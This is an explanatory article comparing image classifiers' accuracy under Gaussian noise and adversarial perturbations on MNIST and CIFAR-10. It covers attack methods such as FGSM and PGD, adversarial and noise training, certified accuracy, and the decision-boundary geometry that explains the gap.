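# Adversarial and Gaussian noise: what MNIST and CIFAR-10 show about the accuracy of deep networks

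## What is being measured when a classifier is tested on noisy or attacked images?

Deep neural networks can classify clean digits and photographs with very few mistakes. To test them on imperfect images, researchers alter the test images and count the mistakes again. The two most common alterations are Gaussian noise and adversarial noise. Gaussian noise shifts every pixel value by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution, regardless of the image or network. An attacker computes adversarial noise for one image and one network to cause a mistake, and the change is often too faint for a person to notice. A network that still works under heavy Gaussian noise can fail on almost every image under adversarial noise. Much of the evidence comes from two small datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the reported percentages are easy to misread because they measure different things.

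### The datasets and the clean baseline

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. According to *The MNIST Database*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges drew it from two older sets, one written by Census Bureau employees and the other by high-school students, and kept the writers of the training images separate from the writers of the test images. Each image is 28 by 28 grey pixels, so a computer stores it as 784 numbers. The original scans were pure black and white, and the greys come only from resizing. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, accordingly call the images "essentially binary", meaning that each pixel represents either ink or no ink.

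Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton created CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 1,000 test images per class. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with separate red, green and blue values, or 3,072 numbers in total. Both datasets store each number as an integer from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 gives a scale from 0 to 1, which is used for all noise levels and attack budgets below.

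A network takes an image's pixel values and produces one score per class. *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences*, a 2021 teaching text, describes a typical network for MNIST. The 784 pixel values enter a convolutional layer, which slides 32 small filters across the image and computes how strongly each patch matches each filter. A pooling layer keeps the largest response in every 2 by 2 block. Another convolutional layer with 64 filters and another pooling layer follow, then a layer of 100 units and ten outputs. A function called softmax turns the outputs into probabilities, and the digit with the highest probability is the answer. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct digit. This small network classifies 99.1% of the test images correctly.

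Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. The best published figure for MNIST is 99.91%, according to *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset* (Hajnal, 2026). That is nine mistakes in 10,000 images, or 0.09%, compared with an estimated human error of about 0.2%. The record is a little flattering because An, Lee and colleagues (2020), who set it in *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition*, combined nine networks by majority vote and selected the parts of the ensemble by their scores on the test set. Their single networks averaged about 99.7%.

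The best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 99.50%, and the median on the public leaderboard used in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) is 98.90%. The survey *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) gives the same 99.50% for the original Vision Transformer, and networks of that family reach 98.7% to 99.1% in *Vision Transformer Finetuning Benefits from Non-Smooth Components* (2026). Robustness researchers mostly work with plainer networks. One they often use, Wide ResNet-28-10, has a clean accuracy of 96.0% in Bunzel's tables. When a paper reports that a standard network (one trained on clean images only) collapses under attack on CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy before the attack is usually about 95%.

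### Distances and error sets

An image with n pixel values is a point in a space of n dimensions. A classifier divides that space into regions, one or more for each class, separated by a surface called the decision boundary. The error set around a test image consists of the nearby points that the classifier labels wrongly. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) describe robustness to both random noise and attacks in terms of this set. Robustness to noise depends on how often a random point near the image lands in the error set, while robustness to attacks depends on the distance from the image to the nearest point in the set.

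Distance needs a definition, and two are in common use. If δ is the list of changes to the n pixel values, then

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2}.$$

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any one value, and the ℓ2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length. The two norms can rank the same pair of changes in opposite orders. Turning a single MNIST pixel from white to black gives a change of size 1 in both norms, while shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a change of 0.1 in ℓ∞ but 2.8 in ℓ2. An attacker's perturbation budget ε is a limit on one of these norms, so it can't be interpreted without knowing which one. For CIFAR-10 the usual budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted these values for its public leaderboard.

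### An average and a worst case

Noisy accuracy at level σ is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the experimenter has added independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value. For a classifier f it estimates

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\Pr_{\eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\eta)=y\big],$$

where x is an image and y its correct label. This is an average twice over, across images and across random draws of the noise η. The corresponding quantity for an attack is

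$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f(x+\delta)=y \;\text{ for every }\; \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\big].$$

Here one bad δ is enough to lose the image, however rare it is among all the changes of that size.

Suppose that, for every test image, one noise draw in a hundred produces an image the network misclassifies. Accuracy on noisy images is then 99%. If an attacker can choose among the same draws, accuracy drops to zero, even though the network and the set of possible changes are the same. A network can therefore have high accuracy on noisy images and very low accuracy under attack, and the gap is not evidence of a faulty experiment.

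Accuracy on noisy images is easy to measure by adding noise, running the network and counting the correct answers. Worst-case accuracy is harder to measure because nobody can try every δ. Croce and colleagues point out that computing it exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Experimenters therefore run an attack and report the share of images the network still classifies correctly, which is called robust accuracy. The usual choice on CIFAR-10 is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. An attack can fail even when a harmful change exists, so robust accuracy is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and a weak attack makes that bound loose.

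Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the exact share, because it counts only test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no change within the budget alters the label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives a formal definition for the ℓ2 norm, in which an image scores 1 if the prediction is right at every point within a radius r and 0 otherwise, and the certified accuracy is the mean score. The method in that paper classifies many noisy copies of each image, and its proof is statistical, with a probability of holding that the user can set as high as desired.

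For one network, one norm and one budget, the figures always stand in the same order:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{exact share}\;\le\;\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{clean accuracy}.$$

The last step holds because an attacker may leave the image unchanged. If a network has 95% clean accuracy, classifies 60% of images correctly under an attack, and is proven robust on 40%, then the exact share of images on which it is robust lies between 40% and 60%. These three numbers can't narrow the range further. Accuracy on noisy images has no fixed place in this ordering.

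### How the attacks and the defences work

Training a network means changing its parameters so that the loss goes down. An attacker who knows the network can run the same calculation in the opposite direction: hold the parameters fixed and change the image so that the loss goes up. Write L(θ, x, y) for the loss with parameters θ, and g for its gradient with respect to the pixel values. For a small change δ, the loss rises by roughly the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. With an ℓ∞ budget each δᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε independently of the rest, so the sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient. The result is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

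$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method requires a single gradient computation. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, applied it with ε = 0.3 to a standard MNIST network, and accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4%.

FGSM relies on the loss being close to linear across the whole budget, which often fails for larger ε. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

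$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

α is the step size, and Π moves the result back inside the budget whenever a step has left it. In the ℓ∞ case, this means trimming any pixel change that exceeds ε. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point within the budget. They used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3 on MNIST, and 7 steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255 when training on CIFAR-10.

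To gauge how close projected gradient descent (PGD) comes to the true worst case, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images per dataset. The runs ended at many different places, but with very similar losses. The paper takes this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though it acknowledges that PGD might miss isolated worse points.

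Adversarial training builds the attack into the training. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The trainer takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each against the current network, updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked images, and repeats with the next batch. The attacked images have to be fresh each time, because a change that fooled an earlier version of the network may not fool the current one. The strength of the attack also matters. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at large budgets, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of images that FGSM produces but had no resistance to PGD. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training iteration with the ten-step attack now common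 on CIFAR-10 takes about nine times as much computation as a regular one.

Noise training is related to adversarial training but takes less computation. It adds random Gaussian noise to the training images, which in effect replaces the inner maximum of adversarial training with an average over random changes. Ford and colleagues drew a new noise level for each image, between zero and a fixed upper limit.

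### Putting noise and attacks on one scale

A noise level σ and a budget ε are not directly comparable, even when they are the same number. The squared length of Gaussian noise is a sum of n squared terms, each averaging σ², so its typical length is

$$\|\eta\|_2 \approx \sigma\sqrt{n}.$$

The approximation is very good in high dimensions. For CIFAR-10, √3072 is about 55.4, so noise at σ = 0.1 has a length of about 5.54, and nearly every draw falls within 0.2 of that. For MNIST, √784 is 28.

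An ℓ∞ budget of ε can be converted to an ℓ2 length in the same way. The longest change it allows moves every value by ε and has an ℓ2 length of ε√n. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 therefore allows an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, which is also the typical length of Gaussian noise at σ = 8/255.

| Dataset | Change | ℓ2 length | Gaussian σ of the same typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | at most 0.5 | 0.009 |
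| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | at most 1.74 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | about 5.54 | 0.1 |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | about 2.8 | 0.1 |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 | at most 8.4 | 0.3 |

On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 is about three times as long as the longest change the usual ℓ∞ budget allows, and eleven times as long as the longest change the usual ℓ2 budget allows. On MNIST, by contrast, an attacker who uses all of the usual budget of 0.3 makes a longer change than Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 or 0.2 does.

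Gaussian noise with σ = 8/255 has about the same Euclidean length as an attack that changes every pixel value by 8/255, but it falls well outside the attack's ℓ∞ limit. Roughly a third of the pixel values move by more than 8/255, and the largest shift in a CIFAR-10 image is usually three to four times σ. The noise also pushes some values below 0 or above 1. Clipping them back to that range shortens the noise, especially on MNIST, where many pixels are pure white.

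### When the label stops being right

All of these measurements depend on the assumption that the original label is still correct for the altered image. Ford and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and Croce and colleagues keep the allowed changes small enough that it should hold. It fails when the changes are large enough. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, from which no classifier can recover a digit.

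The problem can begin well before images become uniform grey. If two images of different classes lie within 2ε of each other, the point halfway between them is within the budget ε of both. A classifier must give that point a single label, which is wrong for at least one of the two. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) therefore includes the condition that differently labelled images lie at least 2ε apart. Where classes overlap, even the best possible classifier makes some errors. Its error rate for a given distribution of images and labels is called the Bayes error, and heavy noise can raise it by making images of different classes indistinguishable.

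Whether an altered image still fits its label depends on how the change is distributed across pixels as well as on its length. Mądry and colleagues found that an ℓ2 budget of 4.5 on MNIST allows changes large enough to confuse a person, even though the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 allows lengths of up to 8.4. A length of 4.5 is enough to flip 20 pixels from white to black, which can add a stroke or erase one. Under the ℓ∞ budget, a white pixel can darken only to 0.3 and a black one can fade only to 0.7, so the digit remains legible. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such clear separation between light and dark pixels, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that even with a budget of 8/255, about one attacked image in ten no longer fits its label.

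## Why does a tiny chosen change succeed where much larger random noise fails?

### The first measurements

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first showed that a deep network with few errors on clean images can fail on nearly identical ones, and named such images adversarial examples. They looked for the smallest change, measured by the ℓ2 norm, that makes a network give a chosen wrong label while every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. An exact search is too hard, so they used an optimisation method called L-BFGS to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label. They then adjusted the weight to find the smallest change that still worked. The search succeeded for every image they tried.

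Gaussian noise served as the control. One MNIST network, with two hidden layers of 100 units and trained on only half of the training images, misclassified 2% of clean test images. Chosen changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.062 per pixel raised the error rate to 100%. Gaussian noise of almost the same size (σ = 0.06) raised it to only 2.2%, and noise at σ = 0.1 raised it to 2.6%. Another test used noise at σ = 1, as large as the whole range from black to white. The digits were hardly readable, but 51% of the answers were still correct.

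The chosen changes also worked, to a lesser degree, on networks they were not made for. A second network with different layer sizes, trained on the same half of the data, misclassified 26.2% of the images that the researchers had altered to fool the first, but only 2.6% of images with random noise of the same size. When the researchers increased the changes to a root-mean-square size of 0.1, the second network's error rose to 98%, compared with 2.8% for noise of that size. So different networks share some of the directions in which a change causes errors.

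Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples form very rare "pockets" spread densely through image space, like the rational numbers among the reals. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation: networks behave almost linearly, and small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a linear function's output. Their fast gradient sign method relies on this near-linearity, so it was partly a test of the explanation. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the method raised the error rate to 99.9% for a softmax classifier without hidden layers and 89.4% for a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

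These changes were larger than those Szegedy and colleagues found with their L-BFGS search. Moving all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives an ℓ2 length of 7, about four times as long. Goodfellow and colleagues also report an error rate of 87.15% on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, but they had rescaled the images to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this ε is not comparable with the usual 8/255.

### Chosen and random changes on CIFAR-10

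Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) made a more systematic comparison in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They split CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class problems, such as aeroplane against cat, and trained a separate convolutional network for each. For every correctly classified image, they computed the gradient of the loss, moved the image in that direction by 256 evenly spaced lengths up to 5, and recorded the shortest length that changed the network's answer. For each image where this attack succeeded, they then tested 2,000 random changes, drawn uniformly from a ball whose radius was a fixed multiple of the successful attack's length. In high dimensions, nearly all points in a ball lie close to its surface, so nearly all of these changes were almost as long as the radius.

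They did the same for Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothing pictures in the MNIST format, and for a set of German traffic signs. The table gives medians for test images, taken over pairs of classes with consecutive numbers in the dataset (nine pairs for CIFAR-10).

| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.80% | 99.4% | 98.51% |
| Correctly classified images that the attack flipped | 89.96% | 53.01% | 77.00% |
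| Of those, flipped by random changes up to 2 times as long | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% |
| Up to 5 times as long | 2.57% | 13.35% | 5.1% |
| Up to 10 times as long | 40.57% | 57.43% | 36.07% |

The last three rows count an image as flipped if any of the 2,000 random changes succeeded. This is a much harsher test than noisy accuracy, which depends on how often a single random change succeeds. Sutton and colleagues show two images that count as flipped at ten times the attack's length. For a picture of a cat, 83 of the 2,000 changes flipped the answer (4.15%), and for an aeroplane only 4 did (0.2%). If these rates are typical, one random change of that length would flip fewer than 2% of the attackable CIFAR-10 images.

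The flip rates also varied widely around the median of 40.57%, with four of the nine class pairs below 17% and five above 40%. This is partly because the random changes were ten times as long as the attacks, and attack length differed between pairs. For bird against cat, the average successful attack had a length of 0.37, so the random changes corresponded to Gaussian noise at about σ = 0.07, and they flipped 6.78% of the attackable images. For horse against ship, the average length was 1.41, which corresponded to noise at about σ = 0.25, and the random changes flipped 44.36%.

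The attack was crude because it tried only one direction per image. So the 10% of images on which it failed were not necessarily robust, and the recorded lengths are upper bounds on the distance to the decision boundary.

### How small changes add up

The simplest case is a classifier for two classes that computes a score w·x + b, where w is a list of n weights, one for each pixel value, and picks the class according to the sign of the score. Adding a change δ to the image shifts the score by

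$$w\cdot\delta = w_1\delta_1 + w_2\delta_2 + \dots + w_n\delta_n .$$

With a budget of ε, the fast gradient sign method gives every term the same sign, so the total shift is εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. Under Gaussian noise, about half of the terms are positive and half are negative, so they mostly cancel. Their sum has an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ‖w‖₂, which equals σm√n if all the weights are the same size. In that case, with σ = ε, the attacker's shift is √n times as large as a typical shift from noise, which is 28 times on MNIST and about 55 times on CIFAR-10.

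The attacker's advantage grows with the number of pixels because a sum of n terms that all push the same way grows like n, while a sum of n random terms grows only like √n. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255, the smallest step the file format can store, in the direction the attacker chooses shifts the score by 12 times the average weight, whereas turning a single value from fully off to fully on shifts it by about one weight.

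Unequal weights reduce the advantage. In general, it equals the sum of the absolute weights divided by the ℓ2 length of w, and ranges from 1 to √n. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, point out that a classifier that depends on only one pixel has no such advantage in the ℓ∞ norm, because only the change to that pixel matters. For weights that point in a random direction, their asymptotic result implies a ratio of about 0.8√n, or 44 on CIFAR-10.

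Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect on a linear classifier that separates the digits 3 and 7. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% after an attack with ε = 0.25. They argued that deep networks share the weakness because designers choose nearly linear components to make the networks easier to train. That argument makes a one-step attack plausible, but it isn't exact enough to show how closely a real network should follow the linear prediction.

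### From an error rate to a distance

In the ℓ2 norm, the shortest way to change the linear classifier's answer is to move the image straight towards the boundary, along w. The distance is

$$d = \frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

Noise has a component along this same line, and components in the n − 1 directions at right angles to it. Only the first matters, because the others move the image parallel to the boundary. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so the component along w is an ordinary one-dimensional normal variable with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of pixels. The noise changes the answer when this component exceeds d in the direction of the boundary. If μ is the probability of that, and Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function (Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t), then

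$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Ford and colleagues give an example in which noise at σ = 0.1 makes a linear classifier misclassify an image 1% of the time. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the boundary is at a distance of 0.23. On CIFAR-10 a typical draw of this noise has a length of 5.54, more than 20 times that distance, yet 99% of draws don't cause a misclassification. For an image with only three pixel values, the same noise would have a typical length of 0.17, which is shorter than the distance to the boundary. The formula for the distance doesn't include the number of pixel values, so adding more makes the noise longer without making it more likely to cross the boundary.

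If a CIFAR-10 image lies 0.25 from a flat boundary, an attacker with the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 needs only half of it to cross. If the weights are evenly spread, the attacker can also succeed by moving every value by 0.0045, about one step on the 0 to 255 scale. Gaussian noise at σ = 8/255 has a typical length of 1.74, seven times the distance to the boundary, but the boundary is eight standard deviations away, so the noise crosses it with a probability below 10⁻¹⁵. At a million noisy copies per second, finding one error would take about 40 years on average.

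Ford and colleagues describe the geometry with a sphere. Nearly all draws of noise have almost the same length, so the noisy copies lie close to the surface of a sphere around the original image. A flat boundary slices off part of that surface. In three dimensions, a plane that slices off 1% of the surface must pass 98% of the way out from the centre. In 3,072 dimensions, it passes only about 4% of the way out, because almost all of the surface lies close to any equator. On CIFAR-10, a random direction is usually within a degree or two of a right angle to the one the attacker would choose.

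Low error rates under noise are therefore weak evidence of safety. In the example with σ = 0.1, cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million would only increase the distance to the boundary from 0.23 to 0.48, which is still within the usual ℓ2 budget.

The formula applies to one image at a time. An average noisy accuracy of 99% might mean that every image fails on 1% of draws, or that 1% of images fail on every draw and the rest almost never do. These two cases imply very different distances, and the average alone doesn't show which one holds.

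### Curved boundaries

Suppose an input in n dimensions lies at distance d from a linear classifier's decision boundary. By the formula, an error rate of 1% allows σ to be as large as d/2.33, and the noise then has a length of about √n/2.33 times d. Published work usually calls this the √d ratio, where d is the number of dimensions rather than the distance.

In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved that the ratio of random-noise length to attack length grows like √n for linear classifiers, where n is the number of pixels, and they measured this ratio on MNIST. They scaled each image to an ℓ2 length of 1 and trained support vector machines, which leave a wide gap between two classes, to separate 4s from 5s. For the linear machine, the average attack had a length of 0.08, while random noise had to reach 0.97 before it changed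 1% of the answers. The ratio is about 12, which matches √784/2.33 for MNIST's 784 pixels. Two machines with curved boundaries, given by polynomials of degree two and three, had ratios of about 11.3 and 10.5. Their boundaries were farther from the images, and they were more robust to both attacks and random noise.

For deep networks, the main theoretical result comes from Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*. They consider an attacker who may combine only m randomly chosen directions out of n, but can pick the best combination. With m = n this is an ordinary attack, and with m = 1 it amounts to random noise. In the linear case, the part of w that lies within the m directions has a length of about √(m/n) times the whole, so the attacker must go √(n/m) times as far to reach the boundary:

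$$\text{shortest successful change} \approx \sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}\; d .$$

Even an attacker confined to a random 1% of the directions can succeed with a change about ten times as long as the shortest one that works. On CIFAR-10, that leaves 31 of 3,072 directions. If the decision boundary is 0.25 away, the attacker needs a change of length about 2.5, which is less than half the length of Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1.

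The result carries over to a curved boundary if the curvature is small enough. To measure curvature, Fawzi and colleagues find the largest ball that touches the boundary at a given point and stays on one side of it. They take the smallest such ball across all points and both sides, and define the curvature as one divided by its radius, R. A flat boundary has zero curvature because a ball of any size fits.

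The size of R that the theorem requires follows from a rough calculation. An attacker restricted to m random directions typically meets a flat boundary about √(n/m) d away from the image. Over that distance, a boundary with radius of curvature R bends away from its tangent plane by about (n/m)d²/(2R). If the bend is small compared with d, the flat prediction still holds. A radius of 5(n/m)d limits the bend to about a tenth of d. The theorem requires R to be at least this radius times a constant that is close to 1 when m is in the hundreds but much larger for a single direction.

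For a single random direction on CIFAR-10, this condition is very strict. Even without the extra constant, R must be more than 15,000 times d. When d = 0.25, that means a radius of 3,840, but the space of possible CIFAR-10 images is only 55 across from corner to corner, so the boundary would have to be almost perfectly flat throughout. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network that violates it may still follow the prediction.

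Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained once on MNIST and once on CIFAR-10. For 1,000 images from each dataset, they searched for the shortest successful change within a random set of directions and divided its length by the predicted length. A ratio of 1 means the prediction was exact.

| Share of directions open to the attacker | Predicted length, as a multiple of d | MNIST, measured ÷ predicted | CIFAR-10, measured ÷ predicted |
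|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 1/16 | 4 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 1/36 | 6 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| 1/64 | 8 | 1.01 | 1.06 |
| 1/100 | 10 | 1.05 | 1.10 |

The averages fit well, but individual images vary, with a standard deviation at 1/100 of 0.34 on MNIST and 0.19 on CIFAR-10. In two-dimensional slices through image space, the boundaries were also nearly flat, except at corners where the regions of several classes meet. The theorem allows these corners because it restricts only the boundary between each pair of classes.

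The table stops at 1/100 of the directions, which is about 8 on MNIST and 31 on CIFAR-10, so it doesn't test a single random direction. On CIFAR-10, the measured length also rises slightly above the prediction as the number of directions falls. Franceschi and colleagues address ordinary noise more directly. They replace the curvature condition with a weaker one, which requires the boundary near the image to lie between two parallel planes. Under this condition, they prove that the √n ratio holds for Gaussian noise and, for typical boundary directions, for most kinds of uniform noise. Their predictions for uniform noise closely matched measurements on a linear MNIST classifier and on VGG-19, a deep network for the much larger photographs of ImageNet. Ford and colleagues tested the formula on trained CIFAR-10 networks and also found that most images lay close to the linear prediction.

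This evidence favours the explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues over the idea that errors lie in scattered pockets. A broad, nearly flat region of errors that begins close to the image explains both measurements. If the errors near an image were isolated points, the distance to the nearest one would not predict how far an attacker must move in a random subspace to find an error.

### Searching for the boundary at random

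Sutton and colleagues put the difficulty of finding a nearby boundary by chance into a theorem. Suppose the boundary is flat, at a distance d, and an experimenter draws random changes uniformly from a ball of radius r around the image, with r at least as large as d. The probability that a draw lands on the other side is at most

$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{d^2}{r^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

This bound shrinks exponentially as n grows. With r = 10d, it is about 1% for the 784 values of an MNIST image and about one in ten million for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Sutton and colleagues conclude that the number of random samples needed to detect such a boundary grows exponentially with the dimension.

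This conclusion depends on holding the length of the random changes fixed. Gaussian noise at a fixed σ gets longer as pixels are added. Substituting its typical length, r = σ√n, into the bound gives approximately ½exp(−d²/2σ²), which doesn't depend on n. This agrees with the formula for μ, where the error rate depends only on d/σ. An experimenter can therefore estimate the distance d to a nearby boundary from a few thousand samples, by raising σ until errors are common enough to count and then applying d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). This estimate assumes that the boundary stays flat out to where the noise lands.

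The CIFAR-10 measurements don't fit the theorem if d is the length of the recorded attack. At ten times that length, 2,000 random changes should produce an error for at most one image in 5,000, but they produced one for 40.57% of attackable images. Most likely, the one-direction attack overestimated the distance to the boundary. For the cat image, the attack had a length of 1.94, and 4.15% of the random changes of length 19.4 caused errors. A flat boundary would give that error rate if it were 0.61 away, about a third of the attack's length. For the aeroplane, the same calculation gives 0.20, about half the attack's length of 0.39. Curvature could also account for some of the discrepancy, and the two explanations can't be separated with these data. If the attack did overestimate the distance, the random changes were more than the stated 2, 5 and 10 times the true distance.

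The same paper describes a case where random changes do reveal the weakness. Two classes each fill a half-ball of radius 1, with their flat faces parallel and a gap between them. A classifier with its boundary midway between the faces makes no errors. If the gap's width is fixed, random changes of a given length become exponentially less likely to cross the boundary as the dimension grows. If the faces touch, the classifier still makes no errors, but the probability that a random change flips a random point no longer falls to zero as the dimension grows.

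This is because points in a high-dimensional half-ball concentrate near its flat face. With no gap between the classes, a typical point is only about 1/√n of the ball's radius from the boundary. The component of a random change that points towards the boundary also shrinks like 1/√n, so the two stay in proportion. About a quarter of random changes as long as the radius cross the boundary, while an attacker still needs only about 1/√n of that length. But without a gap, random changes of ordinary size cause frequent errors, which an experimenter would notice. Sutton and colleagues conclude that random tests can miss adversarial examples because accurate classifiers keep a small but definite margin around typical images.

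### Why the boundary is close at all

The √n ratio compares robustness to adversarial changes with robustness to random noise, but it doesn't determine how large either one is. If every boundary were 5 units away from every CIFAR-10 image, the attacker's advantage over noise would be just as large, but the usual attacks would all fail. Something other than the ratio must therefore explain why the boundaries of standard networks are well under 1 unit from the images.

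The 2015 paper by Fawzi and colleagues offers one possible reason in a toy example. Each image contains a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a tiny amount a in the first class and darker by a in the second. A linear classifier can't detect the line's orientation, but it can classify every image correctly by adding up the pixels. Changing each pixel by a then reverses its answer. For an image with n pixels, the distance to the boundary is therefore a√n, which can be made as small as one likes by reducing a. For images of two by two pixels, a quadratic classifier can use the orientation instead, and its boundary is 0.71 away however small a is. The two classifiers differ in robustness because they rely on different features, but this difference can't be detected from their accuracy on clean images, which is perfect for both.

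Reliance on weak features can't be the whole explanation, because untrained networks also have nearby boundaries. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, studied very wide networks with random weights. They proved that the nearest boundary is usually no closer than about 1/√n of the image's length, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of input dimensions. This matches the upper limit in several impossibility theorems. But a change in any single direction fixed in advance can usually reach a constant fraction of the image's length without crossing a boundary. The gap between chosen and random changes therefore exists before any training. In their experiments, training on MNIST left the distance to the nearest boundary almost unchanged, while training on CIFAR-10 reduced it by a factor of roughly three.

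## How accurate can a deep network be under Gaussian noise?

For an image 0.25 from a flat decision boundary, the formula μ = Φ(−d/σ) gives an error rate under Gaussian noise of less than one in a million at σ = 0.05, 0.6% at σ = 0.1 and 11% at σ = 0.2. Test images lie at many distances from the boundary, so accuracy under noise should stay close to clean accuracy while σ is small and then fall steeply. Both datasets show this pattern, but CIFAR-10 networks start to fail at much lower noise levels than MNIST networks.

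### Networks trained only on clean images

Ford and colleagues tested a standard MNIST network with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, which has a typical length of 8.4. The network's accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 96.9%. Szegedy and colleagues' network still classified about half the images correctly at σ = 1.

On CIFAR-10, researchers usually measure noisy accuracy with a public benchmark, CIFAR-10-C. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) describes it as the 10,000 test images under 19 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity. In 2019, Ford and colleagues tested a standard Wide ResNet-28-10 on it. The network classified about 95% of clean images correctly, but its accuracy averaged over the five severities was 59.3% for shot noise, 62.8% for speckle noise and 53.3% for impulse noise. Shot noise imitates the random arrival of light at a camera sensor and resembles Gaussian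 noise, except that brighter pixels get more of it. Speckle noise grows in proportion to the pixel value, and impulse noise turns scattered pixels fully on or off. Their published CIFAR-10-C results leave out Gaussian noise itself.

### Training on noise

Ford and colleagues also trained Wide ResNet-28-10 on noisy CIFAR-10 images at six noise levels and tested it on new images with the same noise.

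| σ | Typical length of the noise | Accuracy on noisy training images | Accuracy on noisy test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00625 | 0.35 | 100% | 96.0% |
| 0.0125 | 0.69 | 100% | 95.5% |
| 0.025 | 1.39 | 100% | 94.8% |
| 0.075 | 4.16 | 100% | 90.4% |
| 0.15 | 8.31 | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| 0.25 | 13.86 | 99.4% | 62.2% |

Up to σ = 0.025, more noise lowers accuracy only slightly. The error rate then nearly doubles by 0.075 and more than doubles again by 0.15. At 0.25 the network misclassifies more than a third of the test images, yet it makes almost no mistakes on the training images.

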